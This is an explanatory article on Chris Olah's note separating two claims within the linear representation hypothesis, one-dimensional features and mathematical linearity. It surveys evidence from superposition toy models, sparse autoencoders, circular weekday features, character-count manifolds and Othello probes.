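# Chris Olah's definition of linear representations and multidimensional features

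## What confusion was Olah's note trying to clear up?

"What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?" is a short research note from July 2024 by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. It belongs to the field of interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks work by studying the numbers inside them. Much of that work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that a network stores each meaningful property of its input as a direction in space. Olah argued that Anthropic's own statement of the hypothesis had conflated two claims, that every such property is one-dimensional and that properties add up and scale in the way mathematicians mean by "linear". The second claim could be true of a network even if the first were false.

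### Vectors, directions and features

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. In language models the lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so we can't picture the space, but lengths, angles and sums work there as they do on paper. Moving along a direction in this space changes the numbers in fixed proportion to one another.

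Much of the interest in directions comes from word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained networks to predict the next word in broadcast news, then examined the vector each network had learned for each word. Pairs of words that stand in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result very close to "Queen". They then tested 8,000 grammatical analogies (see is to saw as return is to what?) by doing the same arithmetic and picking the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. Their best vectors, 1,600 numbers long, got 39.6% right, where guessing gets a small fraction of one percent. The arithmetic did far better than chance even though the network had not been taught grammar,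 but it failed on most of the analogies, which is easy to miss from the King and Queen example alone.

Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that corresponds to such a direction. They disagree about what the word should mean, but for now, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a noun being plural.

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 768 numbers could hold at most 768 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can exceed that limit. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all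 five, in a pentagon. Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, using directions that are only almost orthogonal. It causes interference, because one active feature also looks like faint activity in its neighbours. In a large space the interference can be small, since the number of almost-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

To find features in a real network, researchers often use a linear probe, a linear function trained to read a chosen property from activation vectors. In a well-known case, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues studied a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They could recover the state of the board from its activations with a nonlinear probe but not with a linear one, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Olah suggested that the network might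 be using different features from the ones the researchers were looking for. Neel Nanda then found that a linear probe does work when it reads whether a square holds the current player's colour or the opponent's, instead of whether it is black or white. Nanda recounts this in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a property named in advance. It is a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a very small language model, and by mid-2024 Anthropic had an SAE that resolved 13 million features. Each entry in the dictionary is one direction, scaled by one number, so the method has an assumption about the shape of features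 built into it.

### Two claims in one formula

That assumption comes straight from the 2022 definition. Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear "if features correspond to directions in activation space". Each feature has its own direction W, and when several features are active with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Suppose a layer has only three numbers, where the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents "this text is French" and (0, 0, 1) represents "this is a question". A French question with strengths 2 and 1 gives the vector (1.2, 1.6, 1). Doubling the strength of "French" changes the vector to (2.4, 3.2, 1) and leaves the question part the same.

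Elhage and colleagues warned that in the formula, only the step from features to activation vector is linear, and the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. They also warned that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, as the Othello case later illustrated.

Olah's note points to a different problem. The formula makes each x a single number and each W a single direction. This one-dimensionality claim leaves no obvious room for a property whose values run in a loop, such as the day of the week or the angle of a line. The formula also combines features by addition and represents a more intense feature as a longer vector pointing the same way. Olah calls these two conditions composition as addition and intensity as scaling. A representation that meets both is mathematically linear in the sense he prefers, however many dimensions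 its features have.

Newcomers often misunderstand the word "dimension" here. A feature's dimension is the number of values that vary from one input to the next, and it does not depend on the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the activation vectors are 768 numbers long. A one-dimensional feature in that model is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, so its W has 768 numbers, but those numbers stay fixed. Only x, a single number, changes with the input. A two-dimensional feature has two fixed directions, each 768 numbers long, and two numbers that change.

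The two claims can come apart in either direction. Picture the days of the week as points on a circle. A network needs two numbers to place a day on it, so the feature is not one-dimensional, yet the network can add the resulting vector to the vectors for everything else it is representing, and can lengthen or shorten it. The opposite case takes more contrivance. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues describe a scheme that packs two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, into a single number t:

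t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean "round down". With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first decimal place holds a rough version of x, and the remaining ones hold y. Each property needs only one number, but scaling no longer represents the intensity of x. Raising x from 0.31 to 0.39 leaves t unchanged, and raising it to 0.40 makes t jump by a tenth. Real networks cannot compute a true jump, but they can approximate one with a steep slope. Elhage and colleagues found that even a crude version with Z = 3 stored evenly spread data more accurately than simple linear compression. They still thought networks were unlikely to use such codes pervasively.

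### How the note came about

Anthropic's researchers had anticipated the question of multidimensional features. The 2022 paper refers readers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", but Olah admits that the team never published the promised appendix and calls the explanation "very overdue". In the meantime, Olah and Josh Batson had run toy experiments with features arranged around a circle, which they described as extremely preliminary in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The same update still summarizes the linear representation hypothesis as the view that directions represent features, without mentioning the circle as a complication.

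In May 2024 Joshua Engels of MIT and four colleagues released "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", which reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The title read like a refutation of the linear representation hypothesis. The circles contradict the hypothesis if it means that features are one-dimensional, but not if it means only that features can be added and scaled. Olah credits the paper with helping Anthropic's team realise that some of their own writing had been unclear.

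Olah's note in turn influenced the final version of the paper (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025). *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* adds "One-Dimensionally" to the draft's title and splits the hypothesis into two parts: that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and that a model's state is a simple sparse sum of them. It disputes only the first part. In a footnote, Engels and colleagues attribute this two-part version to the discussion of their earlier draft, and cite Olah's note as part of that discussion. They add that their circles are "linear" in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and "non-linear" only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. The main disagreement had turned out to be about the word "linear", although their second part does not quite match Olah's mathematical linearity, because it requires sparsity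 and does not specify what happens when a feature grows more intense.

The confusion extended beyond Anthropic. In a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the speaker counts at least three distinct things that researchers have studied under that name. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes another two ideas, linear representation and linear accessibility, that authors have often treated as equivalent, and quotes the 2022 paper as an example. Linear representation concerns how a network writes features into the activation vector, and it lets researchers change a model's behaviour by moving its activations along a direction. Linear accessibility, which probes depend on, concerns whether a linear function can read a feature back out. Olah touches on the same distinction in an aside, where he suggests that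 "almost linearly readable" might one day become a third condition, but is unsure how to formalise it or whether it belongs in the definition.

That tentativeness fits the note's format. It is one of several short items in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a relay of the site's news feed, dates the update to 31 July 2024. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. The note contains no experiments of its own. Olah ends it by doubting that any of its definitions will last, and he never says that researchers must settle their definitions before they experiment.

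### Why Olah ranks one claim above the other

Olah clearly considers linearity the more important claim. He writes that if multidimensional features exist, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, and might even get easier. If representations are not mathematically linear, "it's back to the drawing board", and questions such as how to think about weights are open again.

The remark about weights is very compressed, and it carries most of the argument. Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training, and a layer applies them by multiplying the activation vector by a matrix, here called M, before a nonlinear step. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums. If the activation vector is a sum of features, then

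M(x₁W₁ + x₂W₂) = x₁(MW₁) + x₂(MW₂)

and each feature makes its own separate contribution to what comes next. A researcher can therefore ask how strongly feature 1 in this layer pushes on feature 5 in the next one, and get a number that does not depend on which other features happen to be active. Do this for every pair and the matrix, which on its face is an unreadable block of numbers, becomes a table of connections between meaningful things. In Anthropic's May 2023 update Olah called the entries of this table "ideal weights" and worked out how a network could store them in superposition, with some interference between entries. Two years later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), he read attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, in the same manner. One kind of head maps the feature "X is present" to the feature "say X". Another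 maps it to "the previous word was X".

If feature 1 is two-dimensional, with two directions and two varying numbers, the equation gains a term and a small block of entries replaces feature 1's single entry in the table. Nothing else changes, which is why circular features don't worry Olah. With the digit-packing code, however, the next layer's weights multiply t as a whole, so no weight applies to x or y alone, and there are no entries to put in the table. To find out what the layer does with x, one would have to discover the code and then trace how the network unpacks it.

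How alarming that would be depends on how common such codes are. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues were not very worried about isolated cases, because researchers could reverse-engineer how the network unpacks the code, as they would any other part of its computation. They thought serious trouble would begin only if a network did complex computation without ever leaving the nonlinear code. Researchers would therefore need to go back to the drawing board only if linearity failed widely. Olah ranks the claims by how much interpretability research would lose if each turned out false. That is a good reason to name and test mathematical linearity separately, but it is not evidence that networks have the property.

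## How can a feature with several dimensions still be linear?

Neither of Olah's two conditions for a linear representation mentions dimensions. The first is Composition as Addition. Olah's note in Anthropic's July 2024 update opens with an example of it, King − Man + Woman = Queen, which requires royalty and gender to contribute separate parts to the vector for "Queen". The second is Intensity as Scaling, under which a furious review should have a longer "anger" part than an irritated one, pointing in the same direction. Binary features are an exception to the second condition because they are either present or absent and have no degrees of intensity.

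### Rays and cones

These conditions leave room for features with several dimensions, but they restrict the shapes such features can take. Write φ(z) for the vector that represents a value z at intensity 1, where z might be a weekday, a colour or an angle. By Intensity as Scaling, the same value at intensity r has the vector rφ(z). As r grows from zero, this vector traces a half-line, which Olah calls a ray. Every value has its own ray, and together the rays form a cone with its tip at zero. Lowering the intensity moves each point down its ray, so the whole manifold contracts to the tip. (A constant bias can shift the tip away from zero.)

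Different values of a feature have to point in different directions. If φ(Tuesday) were twice φ(Monday), Tuesday at intensity 1 would be the same vector as Monday at intensity 2. This rules out storing temperature as the length of a vector in one fixed direction, because 20 degrees would look the same as 10 degrees at double intensity. A network could instead bend the temperature scale into an arc around the origin, which gives each temperature its own direction.

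Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it tracks how many characters a line of text contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), which Olah co-wrote, reports that the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve. It takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation, even though a linear function can predict the count almost perfectly. The paper treats the point on the curve nearest to a vector as the model's estimate of the count, and the vector's length as the model's confidence in that estimate.

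Mathematicians call a circle one-dimensional because a single angle fixes a point on it. But a feature whose possible values form a circle also has an intensity, so it needs two numbers, and its rays fill a plane. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a linear feature with k dimensions as a flat k-dimensional subspace. Olah's conditions are more specific, since they give each ray in the subspace its own meaning.

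Some features may break Intensity as Scaling. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies a small network that adds numbers the way a clock adds hours, wrapping around after the largest number. One direction in its activations carries the cosine of an angle. Doubling the cosine gives a different cosine, or a number too large to be a cosine, rather than the same cosine at higher intensity. This is a problem only if the cosine is treated as a feature by itself. If the feature is the angle, with cosine and sine as its two coordinates, doubling both leaves the angle unchanged.

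That reply doesn't work for the other example, a network that predicts which of two US cities lies further north or west. Linear probes recovered the cities' map coordinates very accurately. Doubling both coordinates gives a different location, so the map can satisfy Olah's condition only if the vector has another component that grows with them.

Some of the best-known evidence for linear representations comes from probing and steering, which both use single directions. Olah reconciles this evidence with curved features by treating a ray as, in effect, a one-dimensional feature "locked on" to one value. Researchers who probe for a property chosen in advance, as in the Othello work, look along one ray, and those who add a vector to change a model's behaviour push along one. On this view, such results were always evidence for mathematical linearity, but they don't show that features are one-dimensional.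 A multidimensional feature is like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which has special status.

### A week on a circle

Olah gives no numerical example, so here is an invented one. Place the seven weekdays around a circle of radius 1, with day k at angle 2πk/7 and Monday as day 0. Neighbouring days are then about 51 degrees apart:

- Monday = (1, 0, 0)
- Tuesday = (0.62, 0.78, 0)
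- Wednesday = (−0.22, 0.97, 0)

The third number belongs to a separate one-dimensional feature, "this is a question", whose direction is (0, 0, 1).

A question about Tuesday, with the weekday at intensity 2 and the question at intensity 1, has the vector (1.25, 1.56, 1). Halving the weekday's intensity gives (0.62, 0.78, 1), which still represents Tuesday and leaves the question part unchanged. Switching from Tuesday to Wednesday at intensity 2 gives (−0.45, 1.95, 1), which rotates the weekday part but keeps its length at 2. The weekday feature meets both conditions although it is two-dimensional.

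The question direction is at right angles to the weekday plane. Olah writes that a manifold must be orthogonal to other features, or almost orthogonal under superposition, but adds in a footnote that this is sufficient rather than strictly necessary. Suppose the question direction were tilted to (0.6, 0, 0.8). We could still work out the strength of the question part from the third number in the activation vector, and subtracting that part would leave the weekday. This would fail only if the question direction lay inside the weekday plane. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so this method can't undo every possible sum, and Olah says only that the exact condition is "somewhat more complicated".

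In this example, addition works between different features, but not between two values of the same feature. Monday plus Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97, 0), which has length 1.25 and points in the same direction as Tuesday. A network that added the two vectors to represent a class held on Mondays and Wednesdays would instead represent Tuesday at slightly higher intensity. Adding all seven days gives the zero vector, which also represents the absence of any day.

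The other limit is that a linear probe can't reliably identify the day when intensity varies. A probe along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday at intensity 1 and 0.62 for Tuesday at intensity 1, so it also gives 1 for Tuesday at intensity 1.6. No other linear probe would fix this. Monday at intensity 1 lies halfway between Tuesday and Sunday at intensity 1.6, so any linear function gives Monday the average of the readings for the other two, and can't be high for Monday and low for both of them. A nonlinear rule can identify the day by comparing seven probes, one for each day, and picking the highest.

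### Reading a feature back out

Olah considers a third condition, that a feature be "almost linearly readable". For well-separated one-dimensional features, this follows from the first two conditions, because a probe along one feature's direction picks up little from the others. The vectors for neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel, so a probe for one point also picks up its neighbours, and readability might have to be a separate requirement.

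*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version for features that are either present (1) or absent (0). It calls such a feature ε-linearly represented if some linear function, plus a constant, comes within ε of the correct value on every input. The paper contrasts this with linear separability, which requires only that the function be higher when the feature is present, by any margin. The difference affects what the next layer can compute. If two features are ε-linearly represented with a small error, two neurons are enough to make "both are present" and "either is present" readable in the same sense. If the features are only separable, the next layer may be unable to do this at all. With every day of the week at intensity 1, Monday is separable from the other six days, but even the best linear function is off by 0.40 on some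 days, which is close to half the gap between present and absent.

Requiring features to be linearly readable increases the number of dimensions a layer needs, even when every feature is one-dimensional. Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng calculated the increase in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, released in February 2026. They consider a layer that represents m features by addition, with at most k active at once. If the decoder can be nonlinear, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. The decoder finds the combination of feature strengths that produces the observed vector with the smallest total strength.

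If the decoder has to be linear, the layer needs roughly k² dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that, for a fixed error, it needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that order k² log m is enough. Doubling k, the number of active features, therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the nonlinear case and quadruples them in the linear case. Superposition is possible in both cases, since m can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

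The square arises because interference adds up. When k features are active, a probe for one feature picks up a little from each of the other active features, and in the worst case all these errors have the same sign. To keep their total below ε, each error has to stay below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow like (k/ε)². The bound still holds if the probe has a bias and a standard activation function, and it also holds for binary features.

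Their analysis also explains what can replace orthogonality between features, by distinguishing a feature's representation vector, which the network adds to the activation vector, from its probe vector, which reads the feature. The response of a "cat" probe to "happy" depends on the overlap between the cat probe and the happy representation vector, so those two have to be nearly orthogonal, but the two representation vectors can overlap. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. The probes (1, −0.75) for cat and (0, 1.25) for happy still recover both strengths exactly. If cat has strength 2 and happy has strength 1, their sum is (2.6, 0.8), and the cat probe gives 2 and the happy probe gives 1.

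Garg, Kleinberg and Peng construct extreme cases in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, and each is almost orthogonal to its own probe. These cases depend on long vectors. If the probes and representation vectors have length close to 1 and the reading error is small, each feature's probe and representation point in nearly the same direction, and different features are nearly orthogonal.

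### When the noise is part of the shape

A network can make neighbouring values easier to tell apart by bending their manifold into more dimensions. Suppose the weekday circle gains two dimensions in which the days go round twice as fast, while the original circle shrinks so that every day still has length 1:

day at angle θ = (√0.6 cos θ, √0.6 sin θ, √0.4 cos 2θ, √0.4 sin 2θ)

The days still form one loop in the same order, but the Monday probe now gives 0.29 for Tuesday instead of 0.62, so Tuesday would need an intensity of 3.5 to give the same reading as Monday. The sum of the Monday and Wednesday vectors also no longer points in Tuesday's direction.

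Researchers usually look at such shapes through principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Here the first two components would show a perfect circle and account for 60% of the variation. Olah warns against dismissing the other 40% as noise. He suspects that networks embed manifolds in more complicated ways than their basic shape requires, to put the right distances between values, and that the apparent noise "may be essential to achieving the correct geometry". In an early toy experiment on this issue, published in Anthropic's May 2023 update, Olah and Batson varied how finely a network had to resolve positions on a circle. The network tended to break the circle into discrete units, though they suspected that at the finest scale this was a failure of training.

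Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit Olah's suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues found that as two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. The extended weekday example shows this mildly, as the Monday probe gives −0.49 for Wednesday and −0.29 for Thursday. With 150 dimensions, each count's vector could be similar to its neighbours' and orthogonal to all the others. Gurnee and colleagues show that a rippled curve is the best approximation to this pattern in only a few dimensions.

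In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction, which varies continuously with the value, and that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions (the cosine of the angle between them) falls with distance by the same rule everywhere. Under these assumptions, the directions form a manifold, and the length of a path along it is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values.

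The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If two values a small distance s apart have a similarity of about 1 − cs², for some constant c, their vectors are about √(2c) × s apart. A long path consists of many small steps, each with the same factor, so distance along the manifold is proportional to distance between the values. This doesn't hold for straight-line distance, because a strongly bent curve can bring the vectors for two very different values close together.

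Modell and colleagues tested the idea on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small. For dates, distance along the manifold had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. They call the match for colours only "weakly plausible". The years were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, gave a correlation of 0.99. They tried this scale after the plain calendar had failed, so the 0.99 supports the theory less than the figure for dates does, though it is a good reason to test the scale on other models. All the vectors in these tests had length 1, so the results concern only angles and can't show whether intensity behaves as Olah's second condition requires.

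The same work supports the remark about noise. Modell and colleagues could fit the colours and dates to a simple circle only after discarding all but the first few components. They report that the discarded components "often show clear structure", which they attribute to similarity of meaning being much richer than a calendar or a colour wheel. The weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues plotted in two dimensions also bend through a third.

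### One manifold or many features?

Someone who finds seven weekday vectors in a ring could describe them as one two-dimensional feature, or as seven one-dimensional features that tend to occur in related contexts. Olah allows that both descriptions could be true. He finds it plausible that any multidimensional feature can be understood as a collection of one-dimensional features that serve as its coordinates, and asks when it is more natural to treat the collection as a single feature. He also asks whether some set of coordinates is privileged, in that it describes the manifold especially naturally.

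The character counts show how close the two descriptions can be. Gurnee and colleagues found ten one-dimensional features, each active over its own range of counts, that together reproduce the curve well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes a stronger case for the collection. It reconstructs a curved arrangement of colours from only eight of an SAE's roughly 131,000 latents, using how strongly each latent is active but not its direction. The eight were found by exploratory inspection, so the result shows that a small collection can reproduce the shape, but not whether the network uses that collection.

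A ring can also arise without a multidimensional feature. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Each word was its own on/off feature, yet the network arranged the twelve months in a circle. It saved space by giving overlapping directions to words that often occur together, and January appears with December and February more often than with August. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches such patterns of co-occurrence. In the clock-arithmetic network, no two numbers occurred together more often than any others, so co-occurrence can't explain its circle.

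Olah suggests looking for continuity. He writes that if a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature. Seven strictly on/off features would have no natural way to represent a point in between, but seven features that can be partly active would. On the weekday circle, half of Tuesday plus half of Wednesday has length 0.90 and points in the same direction as the midpoint of the arc between them. By Intensity as Scaling, that vector is midnight on Tuesday at slightly lower intensity, so finding it would not by itself rule out a collection of one-dimensional features.

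## What have experiments shown about each claim?

To refute the claim that features are one-dimensional, researchers have to find a multidimensional feature and show that the network uses it as a unit. To test mathematical linearity, they have to check Olah's two conditions. The evidence against one-dimensionality is much more direct than the evidence for linearity.

### Finding irreducible features

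Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, since you can tell little about how far east a town is from how far north it is. Dog breeds are an example of parts that never occur together, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature is irreducible, and so more than separate features stored side by side, if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

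A smooth circle passes this test. Its coordinates are not independent however we rotate the axes, since one must be zero when the other is at its maximum, and no straight line contains a sizeable share of its points. Seven isolated points, one for each day of the week, are reducible under a strict reading of the definition, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data.

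Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The first measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation where that amount is smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a line. A good candidate for a multidimensional feature has a high first score and a low second score.

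Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidate multidimensional features, even though each SAE latent is one-dimensional. An SAE with only two latents for a circle would need both of them for almost every point, and its training penalises using many latents at once. Training therefore favours spreading many latents around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring latents then point in similar directions, so the researchers clustered latents by direction and rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster at a time.

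"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 latents in GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. Three of these showed circles in calendar order, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. When all the clusters were ranked by a combination of the two scores, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th, though another way of combining the scores put the months 105th. The researchers had already picked out the circles by eye, and they don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters are features they failed to interpret.

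Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months. The circle for days included a "weekend" point between Saturday and Sunday, and the circle for months had "winter" between December and January. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 Mistral clusters by hand and found no other obviously interesting, clearly irreducible feature.

The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks intensity and corresponds to the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone, which is the shape Olah's conditions require.

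### Does the model use the circle?

A circular feature could be a by-product that the model doesn't use, so Engels and colleagues tested three models on calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Meta's Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circular features, but it solved only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give.

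They then edited the circle inside the two models that could do the task. In a prompt about Monday, for instance, they replaced Monday's point on the circle with another day's and set everything else in that activation vector to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this pushed the model's answer towards the correct one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about that day. The edit also worked on the plane that the SAE clustering had found in Mistral without using calendar sums.

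Engels and colleagues also moved the point to different angles and distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius. They concluded from Mistral's answers that the angle encodes the day. This fits the idea that each day has its own ray, but it doesn't show what the radius represents in the model.

They also ran a version of Olah's continuity test. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the activation vectors from layer 30 of 32 on the plane of the ordinary weekdays. The early versions shifted towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next one. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. This is some evidence for a continuous feature, but they only plotted the activations and did not edit them to test whether the model uses the points between weekdays. A blend of separate Monday and Tuesday features would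 also produce points between those two days.

The definition of irreducibility has a related weakness, because it describes how the data are distributed and not how the network uses them. In the calendar tasks, the interventions make up for this by testing what the network does. They are good evidence against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but a handful of circles among thousands of clusters is weak evidence against the claim that most features are.

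### A curve that the model computes with

Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character counts is a second counterexample, and researchers have worked out far more of its mechanism than they have for the first. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit.

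The current count and the line width each have their own curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a given count lines up with a slightly larger width. Where a head attends depends on a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. After the rotation, the dot product peaks when the line is nearly full. With one-dimensional features, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and that product grows with both instead of peaking where they nearly match.

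A single head can't determine how much space is left on the line, because it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets can determine it together. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time.

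Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. In the first, deleting the six-dimensional subspace that contains the curve substantially harmed predictions only where the next item was a line break. In the second, the last line of a prompt had 42 characters and the line width was about 50, so "aluminum" did not fit. Gurnee and colleagues swapped in the average vector for other character counts, which changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

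They also found that each of the main counting heads in the first layer writes almost along a single ray, and that the curve appears only when their outputs are added. However, this is addition within one feature, and Composition as Addition is mainly about combining different features.

The experiment rules out the idea that a single direction represents the character count. It does not rule out the family of one-dimensional features described earlier, which can explain the same mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues find the geometric description simpler, but finding it took a lot of researcher time and depended on knowing which quantity to look for.

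*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a more general method for quantities that researchers can name in advance. The method learns which functions of a quantity a linear probe can predict, then uses them to reconstruct the manifold. Modell applied it to the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b and found a curve for the years 1950 to 2020. Adding vectors that trace this curve made the model more likely to complete prompts with a chosen year.

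### Why SAEs rarely show a whole manifold

Engels and colleagues found only a few circles, which could mean that such features are rare or that SAEs break them up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give reasons to suspect that SAEs break them up. They say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct all of it. An SAE can instead shatter the manifold, with separate latents for separate regions, or dilute it across many redundant, overlapping latents, so that no small group is enough.

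The first test used artificial data with a known right answer. SAEs with 512 latents were trained on sums of points from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when they used about four latents per input. The manifolds shattered when the SAEs used fewer latents and became diluted when they used more.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B. As the researchers used more latents to reconstruct each of the model's manifolds, the reconstruction kept improving, even when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupied. This is the pattern of dilution. On the manifold for calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the year's final digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Someone who inspected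 only one of these latents would have little reason to suspect that it was part of a timeline.

This also casts doubt on the clustering method. In a comparison covering colours, days and temperature, latents from the same manifold often did not point in similar directions, so grouping them by direction failed. Grouping them by whether they tend to be active together or exclude one another worked much better. Bhalla and colleagues used this kind of method to recover known manifolds and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The comparison was small, with only three latents per manifold. Still, because Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, their short list is weak evidence that multidimensional features are rare.

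### Othello and the choice of features

The best-known test of mathematical linearity is the Othello work mentioned earlier. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied a small language model trained only on lists of legal moves. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Editing the activations to change the nonlinear probe's output also changed which moves the model predicted, so the model was using the information.

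Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that labelling Othello discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white" raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6%. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black. No linear function of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can read colour poorly even when it reads m and t well.

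The relabelling also led to a simple way of controlling the model. This is more convincing than better probe scores alone, because a change of features can make almost any code look linear. Nanda and colleagues changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector to the activations. The model's predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The more complicated nonlinear method gave 0.12. This result supports Composition as Addition but provides little evidence about Intensity as Scaling, because a disc is either mine or not.

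In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. This strengthens the case that such models represent the board, which is a separate question from whether they represent it linearly.

### A network that stores position as length

The clearest counterexample to mathematical linearity comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry all their memory in one activation vector. The smallest ones gave each symbol a direction but marked its position by the vector's length, which shrank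 as the sequence went on.

A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and shrink the second symbol's vector to a tenth:

- AA = (1.1, 0)
- AB = (1, 0.1)
- BA = (0.1, 1)
- BB = (0, 1.1)

These four points lie on a straight line, and the second symbol alternates A, B, A, B along it, so no linear probe can separate the As from the Bs. The vectors are still sums, but Intensity as Scaling fails because shrinking A's vector moves A to a later position instead of making it fainter.

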